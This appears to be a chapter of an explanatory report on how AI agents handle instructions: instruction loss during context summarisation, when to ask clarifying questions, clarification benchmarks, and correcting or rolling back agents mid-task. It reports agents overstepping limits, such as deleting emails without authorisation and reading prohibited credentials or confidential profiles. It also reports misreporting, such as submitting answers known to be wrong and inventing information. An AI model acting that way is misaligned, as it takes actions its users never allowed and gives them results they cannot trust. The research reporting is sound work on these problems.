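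When CrewAI's learning option is on, a model extracts general lessons from a reviewer's written comments, stores them and applies them to later runs. In CrewAI's example, a reviewer writes "Always include citations for factual claims", and on the next run the software adds citations before the reviewer sees the text. This can spare reviewers from repeating many corrections. But the model determines how broadly a comment applies, and it could turn "the extra €2,400 is agreed freight" into a lesson that this supplier's freight charges are always acceptable.

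Feedback that exists only in the context may not last even one task, because it can disappear when the harness summarises the history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user told it not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the history was summarised. Afterwards, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

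The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the instruction seems to explain most of the deletions. The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message each, so they are not 100 independent trials. The experiment also used only one model, gpt-oss-120b, which is fairly weak.

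In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that on average only 17% survived summarisation. The rate was higher in the 44 coding sessions between real users and agents that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, where a language model judged that 81% of 269 instructions survived the next summary. Much of the difference probably comes from the conversations used, since Wang and colleagues built many of theirs by joining separate ones together.

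In the real sessions, however, the losses depended heavily on the type of instruction. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue, and that an agent can continue without a prohibition. The agent can also recover many requirements by rereading its own files, whereas a remark such as "do not touch the payment module" may exist nowhere else. Repeated summaries make this worse. In another of their experiments, where the task came with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two.

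Wang and colleagues propose keeping instructions in a separate list. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to the list, which the harness attaches to every summary. In their tests, over 90% of the instructions survived, and the agent's model followed them in 93% to 96% of cases.

A list only repeats the instruction to the model, which may still ignore it. The inbox agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions even when the instruction was repeated after the summary. A prohibition on payments therefore also needs a rule in the harness.

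## Clarifying ambiguous or incomplete instructions

A form deals with incomplete instructions before the work starts. If a purchase request has a required field for the delivery address, nobody can submit the request without one. Everyone who fills in the form has to answer the same questions, even if some are pointless for them. An agent usually starts from a sentence or two of free text, such as "order new chairs for the Lyon office". This task is underspecified, because the instructions omit things the agent needs (how many chairs, at what price) or leave them open to several readings. No empty field shows that something is missing, so the agent has to notice the gap itself. If it can't find the missing information by looking it up, it has to guess or ask a clarifying question.

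### When a question is worth asking

By making a field required, a designer decides once, for every case, that the answer is worth the trouble of giving it. An agent has to weigh this up for each gap. According to Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it, and otherwise carries on. They count three costs: a question interrupts the person, holds up the work until the reply comes, and erodes the person's trust if there are too many. In its simplest form, the rule follows the same logic as the threshold for reviewing invoices in a workflow:

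ask if p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the loss from asking the question.

Suppose a wrong guess causes 60 minutes of rework and a question takes 5 minutes of somebody's time. If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing causes an average of 18 minutes of rework, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 5%, the average is 3 minutes, so the agent should guess. The two options take the same time on average when the chance is 5/60, or about 8.3%.

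A firm can check confidence scores against past invoices, but many of the gaps in an agent's instructions are new to it, so p, the chance of error, has to come from the model's own estimate. If the agent estimates p at 5% when it is really 30%, it will not ask, and will lose an average of 13 minutes more than if it had asked.

The loss from a wrong guess can differ greatly between gaps in the same task. Choosing the wrong font for a report takes a minute to fix, while paying the wrong supplier may cost thousands of euros, so an agent that is equally sure of both guesses should perhaps ask only about the supplier. An early answer usually prevents more loss than a late one. The risk of at least one wrong guess also grows with the number of gaps. If a task has four independent gaps and each guess is 70% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is only 24%.

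Pu and colleagues tested whether agents consider the burden a question places on the user. They created 285 underspecified variants of tasks from three existing benchmarks by removing information, and let the agents question a simulated user. In one experiment, they varied how the agent's instructions described this user. One version described a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. In 300 runs with each description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124.

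Without any questions, the agent reached 39.3% of the intermediate goals on average. Asking the executive 124 questions added 16.7 points, or 0.13 per question. The supervisor received 142 more questions than the executive, which raised the gain to 25.6 points, but these additional questions added only 0.06 points each. The agent therefore seems to have dropped the less useful questions when the user was busy, as it should under the rule. Whether the additional questions were worth asking depends on how valuable the supervisor's time is.

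Other models were less selective or hardly asked at all. On the variants made from coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%, compared with 96% on the original tasks. All of these models date from 2025.

### What instructions leave out

Pu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of missing information. The table gives an example of each from the invented firm.

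| Kind | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the person wants | "Deal with the Lyon invoices" could mean paying them or only checking them |
| Constraint | A limit, threshold or method | "Pay the urgent ones" does not say which invoices count as urgent |
| Input | The file, system or data to use | "Use the latest price list", when the folder contains a draft and an older approved version |
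| Context | Knowledge that people at the firm take for granted | "Send it to the team" does not say which team |

Only some gaps in instructions affect whether an agent succeeds. To identify them, Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each candidate variant of a task without letting them ask questions. If every run failed, the missing information was critical. If some runs succeeded and others ended differently, the agents were guessing. If every run succeeded, the agents could infer what was missing, so the gap was harmless. Of 233 candidates made from simulated office tasks, 146 were critical, 54 had varying outcomes and 15 were harmless.

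The remaining 18 were no longer underspecified, because removing the information had turned them into different but complete tasks. For example, "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users" without the age range. Pu and colleagues excluded such cases from the test, but they happen in practice when somebody forgets to mention a condition. Even an agent that is good at asking clarifying questions then has no reason to suspect that something is missing.

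Vague wording can cause more trouble than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption, but they were more likely to notice the gap when the detail was left out entirely.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks with gaps that they discover as they work. Half of its 300 tasks are changes to real software projects, and half are questions that the agent must answer by writing an SQL database query. Trained annotators planted 1,131 gaps in these tasks, usually three to five in each. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, such as the duration that makes a racing driver's pit stop "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East. The other 22% are contradictory,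 such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in the south.

The researchers rejected any gap that an agent could close by searching or by trying a common default, such as three retries after an error. They also kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the information. A wrong guess is therefore nearly certain to ruin the task, which puts p in the rule close to 1. Many gaps in ordinary work are much easier to guess, so not asking does less damage there than these results suggest.

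The agent has a tool for asking a simulated person questions. A language model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions about the SQL tasks but could not look at the database. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. "Quick pit stops" may seem clear until the agent finds that nothing in the database defines it. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps, as would a form unless its designer had already run into the same problem.

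To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues use two proportions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent cannot get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything, because the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average would be 44%. Resolving all five gaps at the same precision would raise the score only to 14.8%.

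Ask-F1 does not measure whether the questions save more time than they take. At 5 minutes each, the 50 questions take 250 minutes, while avoiding four 60-minute mistakes saves 240, so the agent should have asked fewer. If it had resolved the same four gaps with 20 questions, they would have taken 100 minutes and saved 240, but Ask-F1 would still be only 32%.

The table shows the main results. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs was correct.

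| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
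| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Opus 4.6's score on SQL fell from 90.7% to 39.3% even though it closed most of the gaps, because a solution is correct only if the agent closes every gap in the task. If it had an independent 61% chance of closing each of four gaps, it would close all four in 14% of runs. It would then succeed at least once in three runs on 36% of tasks, which is close to the actual 39.3%.

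The two GPT models failed mostly by not asking for clarification. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per SQL task. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but silently dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems but did not always act on them. In 20 of its SQL failures, it pursued the wrong objective or invented information even though it could have asked. In 8 of those, it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

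None of the four models resolved more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on these tasks than on SQL, while the two GPT models did somewhat better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in software tasks with common solutions because they have learned so much general engineering practice, and that an undefined business term in a database is easier to spot.

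These models date from early 2026, and newer ones do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.67. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 77.33, while GPT 6 Astra scored 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.00. The leaderboard score is unlabeled and not comparable with the original paper's figures, since Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 on the leaderboard but solved only 24% of all tasks in the paper. The best current models score about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard, but progress has been uneven, with GPT 5.6 Sol scoring 32.33 against 39.67 for the older GPT 5.5.

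### Unclear goals and unclear limits

Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness. After running HiL-Bench tasks in five harnesses, Scale Labs concluded that knowing when to ask is now a capability of the whole system, not just the model. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this more systematically, using seven versions of each of 48 adapted practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. One version has complete instructions, while in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Constraints are defined as what the agent may access or change, which is narrower than in LHAW.

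The researchers ran each of the 20 pairings of five models and four harnesses three times on every version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Agents could ask for clarification, but nobody answered.

Each run received separate scores for completion, meaning the agent did the required work, and compliance, meaning it kept to the intended constraints, including any that its instructions left out. In the directory task, for example, an agent that sets the permissions correctly but reads a prohibited credentials file has completed the task without complying.

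| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Both | Both, estimated if the agent's questions had received answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
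| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Unclear context also prevented many agents from finishing, and the models processed about 62% more text than with complete instructions, perhaps because the agents spent longer locating and comparing possible sources.

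The 4.7% compliance figure comes from runs in which the request did not state the restriction and the environment contained tools that could break it, so the agents were not disobeying anyone. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because the agents could see that some restriction existed, but more than half of those runs still violated its intended meaning. For instance, one scheduling task prohibited clearly secret material but described tools for reading people's profiles as resources for the job.

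Unclear constraints are dangerous because an agent can violate them and still produce a result that looks correct. For example, a person who receives a correct schedule may never learn that the agent read confidential profiles to make it. People will notice an unclear goal, however, when they receive no result or the wrong kind of result.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions would have helped if somebody had answered them. For each run, they calculated

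estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and otherwise 0. J is 1 if the run completed the task and complied, and otherwise 0. F is the share of successful runs by the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. If an agent asks a question and fails because no reply comes, but succeeds in two of its three runs with complete instructions, the failed run counts as 0.67. If the agent had failed without asking, the run would count as 0.

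When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. Agents seldom asked about constraints, so when those were unclear, average compliance rose only from 25.7% to 30.1%, and most violations would remain. An agent cannot get far without a goal, which gives it an obvious reason to ask, but it can finish a task without a clear restriction, so nothing prompts it to stop. In terms of the ask-or-act rule, an agent missing a restriction behaves as if p were almost zero.

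The estimate covers only the questions that agents asked. If every agent had asked and received complete information, the same formula would give 76.5% for every version. The small gain for constraints is therefore evidence that agents fail to notice the missing information, not that an answer would be of little use. For the runs that did include a question, the estimate is probably too high because it counts any request for clarification, even one about the wrong thing, and assumes that the answer supplies everything missing.

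The estimate may also explain why Huang and colleagues found missing information more harmful than ambiguous information, whereas Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could be worse. An agent given no goal usually fails if nobody replies. But it is more likely to ask than an agent given an ambiguous goal, and it does better once the estimate includes replies.

Agents using the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 percentage points lower than that of the Codex harness when nobody answered the agents' questions, but an estimated 6.4 points higher when they received answers. A firm that tests agents without answering their questions could therefore choose the wrong harness.

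Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may access. A firm could require everyone who starts a task to fill in a field answering the question "Which files, accounts or people are off limits?" This takes perhaps a minute and is often unnecessary, but it can reveal restrictions that the agent would not have asked about. The harness can then enforce some of the answers, for example by blocking access to a folder.

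### Better questions through prompting and training

The easiest way to get an agent to ask better questions is to improve its prompt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, starts from the problem that a model's stated confidence doesn't show why it is unsure. An agent buying a shirt may be unsure because the shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a colour. Both lower the confidence score, but only the missing colour calls for a question to the user.

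Matsnev's prompt therefore makes the agent rate its confidence in each action and its uncertainty about the request before it acts. An uncertainty of 0 means that the goal is fully specified, 0.5 that at least one detail is open and 1 that critical details are missing. If the uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask for clarification.

Matsnev tried this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which were underspecified. The score was again a harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it measured only whether the agent asked at all in each task. It was about 0.28 higher on average than with a single confidence number. Results varied widely between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked in 83% of the underspecified cases and GPT-5.1 in only 11%.

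The method may also lower the overall success rate. Across all the tests, including some without planted gaps, it averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest prompt. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself. Because each task was run only once, the 1.6-point difference could be partly due to chance.

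A firm cannot directly use the 8.3% from the earlier calculation as the threshold, because the reported uncertainty is not a probability. The scale is coarse, and its meaning differs between models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of underspecified household tasks in which GPT-5.1 asked for clarification fell from 62% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp still asked in 98%.

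Training can go further, because it can reward the model for what a question achieves. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model whose only job is to ask questions on behalf of an agent. The reward for a question is the amount by which the exchange makes the user's true goal more probable in the model's estimate:

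reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] ÷ length of the goal

In a shop's customer service, for example, "Which of your two orders do you want to return?" would earn a positive reward if the answer singles out one order. Saying nothing earns zero. A pointless question can earn a negative reward, because the extra text may distract the model and make the true goal look less likely. During training, the simulated user had to reveal details only in reply to specific questions, because with a more helpful user the model could have earned the same reward by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

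Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents on retail and airline customer service. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model almost five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. When they varied the maximum number of questions in a separate test, success was highest at a medium limit and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to irrelevant text building up in the context.

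The gain of 3.7 points looks small because clarification could add little. One agent's success rate was 15.4% with vague instructions, 17.8% when the trained questioner was added, and 18% when the agent received the user's complete intentions at the start. Most of this agent's failures had causes other than vague instructions, so no question could have prevented them.

Information gain rewards a useful question, but it does not directly penalise a model for failing to ask one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, therefore use two rewards. One is a version of information gain based on the correct answer. The other scores only the decision whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for either not asking about an ambiguous query or asking about a clear one. It scores 0 when it does not ask about a clear query.

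Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to answer questions about financial tables. One untrained version was instructed to ask for clarification before answering, and it did so every time. Another untrained version could choose whether to ask. It asked about 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones, so its questions had little to do with ambiguity. After training, the model asked about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones.

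This is a big improvement, but only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. When most instructions are clear, asking about even a modest share of the clear ones can mean that people spend most of their answering time on unnecessary questions.

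A question can also be useful but impossible for the user to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using bug reports with information removed. Users can often share an error message or say which version they run, but they can rarely answer a question like "What is the middleware execution order?" The researchers first estimated which kinds of information best predicted a successful repair, and error details ranked highest, although the ranking is uncertain. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask varied questions that the report had not already answered, that the user could answer and that concerned the more valuable information.

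| Questions asked by | Faults repaired | Questions per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI made only three more repairs than GPT-5 across the 250 reports tested, a difference that may be due to chance. The evidence that it asks fewer questions is stronger. The most striking result is in the fourth row, where a model that asked 2.5 questions per fault without considering what users know did hardly better than one that asked none. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that useless exchanges clutter the agent's context and harm its work.

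Trinh and colleagues also used training. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question that targeted a planted gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a final bonus for the share of gaps found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking rather than acting increases the reward on average if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Training improved both the questions and the share of tasks solved. A model trained only on SQL tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa.

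### Simulated users and real ones

In all of these experiments where the user replies, the user is a program. It has a list of exact answers in HiL-Bench, the full report in the study of software faults, and the true intent in the study of financial tables. It replies immediately, however many questions it gets. A real user may be unavailable, not know the answer, or give a wrong one.

The ask-or-act rule can take this into account. If r is the probability that the agent is still wrong after the reply, it should ask only if

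(p − r) × L > c

Suppose again that the agent's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong. With a perfect reply, r is zero, and asking takes 5 minutes of somebody's time but saves 18 minutes of rework on average. If the clerk knows the answer only half the time and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, r is 15% and asking saves 9 minutes. If the clerk always answers but is wrong 20% of the time, asking saves 6 minutes, only one more than it takes. This calculation leaves out the risk that a confident wrong answer may stop the agent from looking for evidence that would have corrected it.

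Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. The tool in HiL-Bench rejects broad questions and resolves at most one gap per question, whereas a colleague asked "Is there anything else I should know?" might offer several useful facts. The simulated user in the study of software faults can answer only from the report, while the person who wrote it may remember more.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete answers over several turns, and leave this to future work. Pu and colleagues measured the gain from each question but left the time people spend answering to later work. A firm that wants to apply the rule therefore has to measure c with its own staff.

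## Correcting a misunderstanding once work has begun

A clarifying question can prevent a mistake, but people often discover a misunderstanding only when they see the work going wrong. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay the €2,400 freight charge owed to "Moreau", and the firm uses two hauliers of that name. The agent picks Moreau Transport. It confirms the delivery, looks up the company's bank details, drafts a payment, emails the company about it, and sends the money. The clerk sees the email and types "I meant Moreau Frères".

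### Returning a case to an earlier step

In a workflow, the designer decides in advance where to send a case that contains a mistake. For example, if a reviewer presses "wrong supplier", the case might return to the step "select supplier" and then go through the later steps again. The teaching slides *Advanced Process Modeling* present such rework as a loop with one entry point and one exit point. In the formula for workflows, the rule d maps the reviewer's answer to an earlier step.

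Going back to an earlier step does not by itself undo anything. If the workflow has already emailed the wrong haulier, repeating the steps sends a second email and leaves the first uncorrected. BPMN therefore lets the designer attach a compensation handler to an activity. *Compensation events*, in Camunda's process engine documentation, describes the handler as another activity that reverts the effects of the first. The engine runs the handler when the process reaches a compensation event. If several activities need reverting, the engine starts with the one that finished last, according to Camunda's *Cancel and Compensation Events*. For the Moreau payment, the engine could request a refund, then email a correction, then delete the draft.

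The loop repeats every step after its entry point, which may include a delivery check that nobody doubted. A handler exists only where the designer thought something might need undoing.

### Changing the next action and undoing earlier ones

An agent has no such loop. The clerk's correction enters the context, and the next action will probably concern Moreau Frères, but the email and the payment to Moreau Transport remain. Nobody has listed which earlier actions depended on the choice of haulier, so the agent has to work that out and then repair the damage with further actions.

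*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore the agent's earlier knowledge by cutting the context back to that point. It can only partly undo the agent's changes to the world, and how much it can undo depends on the actions taken, which Zhai and colleagues sort into four classes.

| Class | How far the agent can undo the action | In the Moreau example |
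|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It changed nothing, so there is nothing to undo | Reading the delivery record and the bank details |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Drafting the payment, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Another action makes up for it, at a cost | Emailing the haulier, which needs a second email |
| Irreversible | Nothing undoes it at an acceptable cost | Sending the money, once the transfer has settled |

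If a correction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, the extra work or expense of compensating for it is unavoidable. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent cannot fully do what the person now wants. A better model cannot change this once the action has been taken, but tools can be designed to keep more actions reversible. For example, a payment tool that holds every transfer for an hour would make a mistaken payment reversible during that hour.

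The person must also choose how to deliver the correction. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes steering, which means sending a message while the agent works, from interrupting, which discards the rest of the current turn. For changes that are not urgent, it recommends steering and telling the agent that it need not restart. But if the payment has not gone out yet, the clerk should interrupt, because the agent may send the money before it reads the message.

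Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for deciding how far back to go. The software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the revised task, returns to the point just before it, and undoes or compensates for what it can from there on. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, the rule produced work about as good as a full restart did, while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools were simulated and already labelled by class, and each revision contradicted a compensable action, so the conflicts were probably easier to find than in ordinary work.

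The rule can also go back too far or not far enough. In the example, the earliest conflict that counts under the rule is the email, so the draft payment to the wrong company stays in place unless the agent notices it when making its new plan. If the agent had sent the warehouse a correct message after that email, the rule would still require a correction.

### Which earlier work still stands

To keep only the valid work, the software has to track which results depend on which parts of the request. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three results remain valid. If the user says "never mind the fancy options", the agent has to drop the rating filter. If the user would rather be near the airport, the location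 results are no longer valid, and neither are the rating results, because they came from the wrong list of hotels.

In the last case, it is easy to keep the result by mistake, because someone looking only at the rating filter sees that the requested rating has not changed. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can always be both safe and as efficient as possible if it considers only a step's own condition and whether that condition changed. The rule must also consider what happened to the steps that supplied the data.

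Chowdhury compared two ways of using a language model to decide which earlier results are still valid after a user changes a request. The first asks the model about each result separately. The second asks it once what kind of change the user made, then uses ordinary code to find the results affected. On 1,080 simulated changes to travel plans, keeping every valid result would have cost 43% less than restarting. GPT-4o achieved 44% of that saving when it judged each result separately. When it classified the change once, it achieved 90%, even though the requests were reworded to make them less obvious. In a test with more complicated dependencies, it reused 30 outdated results when it judged them separately and none when it classified the change once.

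*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to work with several branches, some still running when the correction arrives. The software records which data each step reads. When something changes, it cancels the running steps that depended on it, holds back those that have not started, and repeats only the affected steps that are still needed. In two test applications, this took 41% to 56% fewer model calls than a full restart and 31% to 44% fewer than repeating everything after the earliest conflict. If the records are incomplete, the software repeats more work to be safe.

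How much work this saves in practice depends on the corrections people make. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users sent to coding agents during a task, and judged 20 of them to be revisions. Three affected a single chain of steps or the whole task, ten affected everything after a certain point, and six seemed to leave a separate branch untouched. One arrived too late to save any work. The researchers chose the messages for variety, so these proportions are not typical.

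Both methods need a record of dependencies, which a workflow diagram provides more readily than an agent's free-form history. Neither reverses effects on the outside world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory offer any form of rollback, and that undoing external effects such as payments is rarer still. As with a resumed LangGraph node, restoring a saved state can repeat outside actions unless the software records which ones it has already issued (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). If the firm restores the agent to the moment before the payment, for example, the agent needs a record that €2,400 has already left the account.

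### Old assumptions after a correction

Even a clear correction may not fully replace the first interpretation. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) describes an assistant that has to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review" and assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the text still sounds written to impress a board.

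To test whether the timing of a clarification matters, Lin and colleagues gave models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of the tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and in 42.8% when it came afterwards. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose, probably because an early assumption affects the structure of a program, while a sentence can be changed without rewriting the rest of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, including its own. Both models tested are from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

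An agent can also keep using old information because it appears more often in the context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an outdated value when the new one is also in the context. In open models, they could recover the new value from the model's internal state while it was giving the old one, so the model still had the information but failed to use it. Their mathematical analysis of a very small model suggests that this can happen because several old values together attract more attention than the single current one. An agent that has read "Moreau Transport" in twenty tool results might therefore keep using that name after the clerk mentions "Moreau Frères" once.

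Removing the old history can help a great deal. In one of Chowdhury's experiments, the task changed after GPT-5 had begun work. GPT-5 succeeded in 11% of runs when it kept its earlier work and the full conversation, no more often than when it restarted. When the software kept the work but replaced the conversation with a summary of what was done and what remained, it succeeded in 52%. Lin and colleagues found that explicitly rolling back the old interpretation reduced its traces. A clerk could therefore name the right company and add "discard the bank details and the draft for Moreau Transport."

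An outdated assumption can also persist outside the agent's context. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 165 web tasks, with a user message arriving after 60% of the expected actions. In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times, and the user then changed the starting point to Randyland. One agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so its answer was about the wrong journey.

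The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the tasks (55%) when the message added a missing detail and 89 (54%) when it corrected a mistake. Without the message, it completed 22 and 4, respectively. Mistral Large 3 completed only 36 tasks (22%) with the missing detail. The messages clearly helped, but these figures do not show how much the delay lowered the success rate, because the comparison runs never included the information.

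Frequent correction is hard for newer models as well. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals and adjusts the requirements of a programming task over several turns. When the user corrected details like a demanding expert instead of acting neutrally, the share of tasks solved fell from 29.3% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 29.3% to 25.3% for GPT-5.5. Both agents also took many more steps. Some runs failed because a new requirement led the agent to break something that had worked.

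### The value of a late answer

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of missing information changes as work proceeds. It used 84 underspecified tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection, with the agents' tool for asking questions switched off. A message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work, defined as the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. In two further conditions, the agent had the fact from the start or never received it.

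The experiment consisted of 6,048 runs, with three runs per condition and four models, three of which were run on every benchmark. The measure is pass@3, the share of task-model pairs in which at least one of the three runs succeeded. The table omits background context, which had few tasks, and constraints on TheAgentCompany, where every run failed.

| Benchmark and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
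|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas (short tasks with many tools)** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| **TheAgentCompany (simulated office work)** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
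| **SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs)** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

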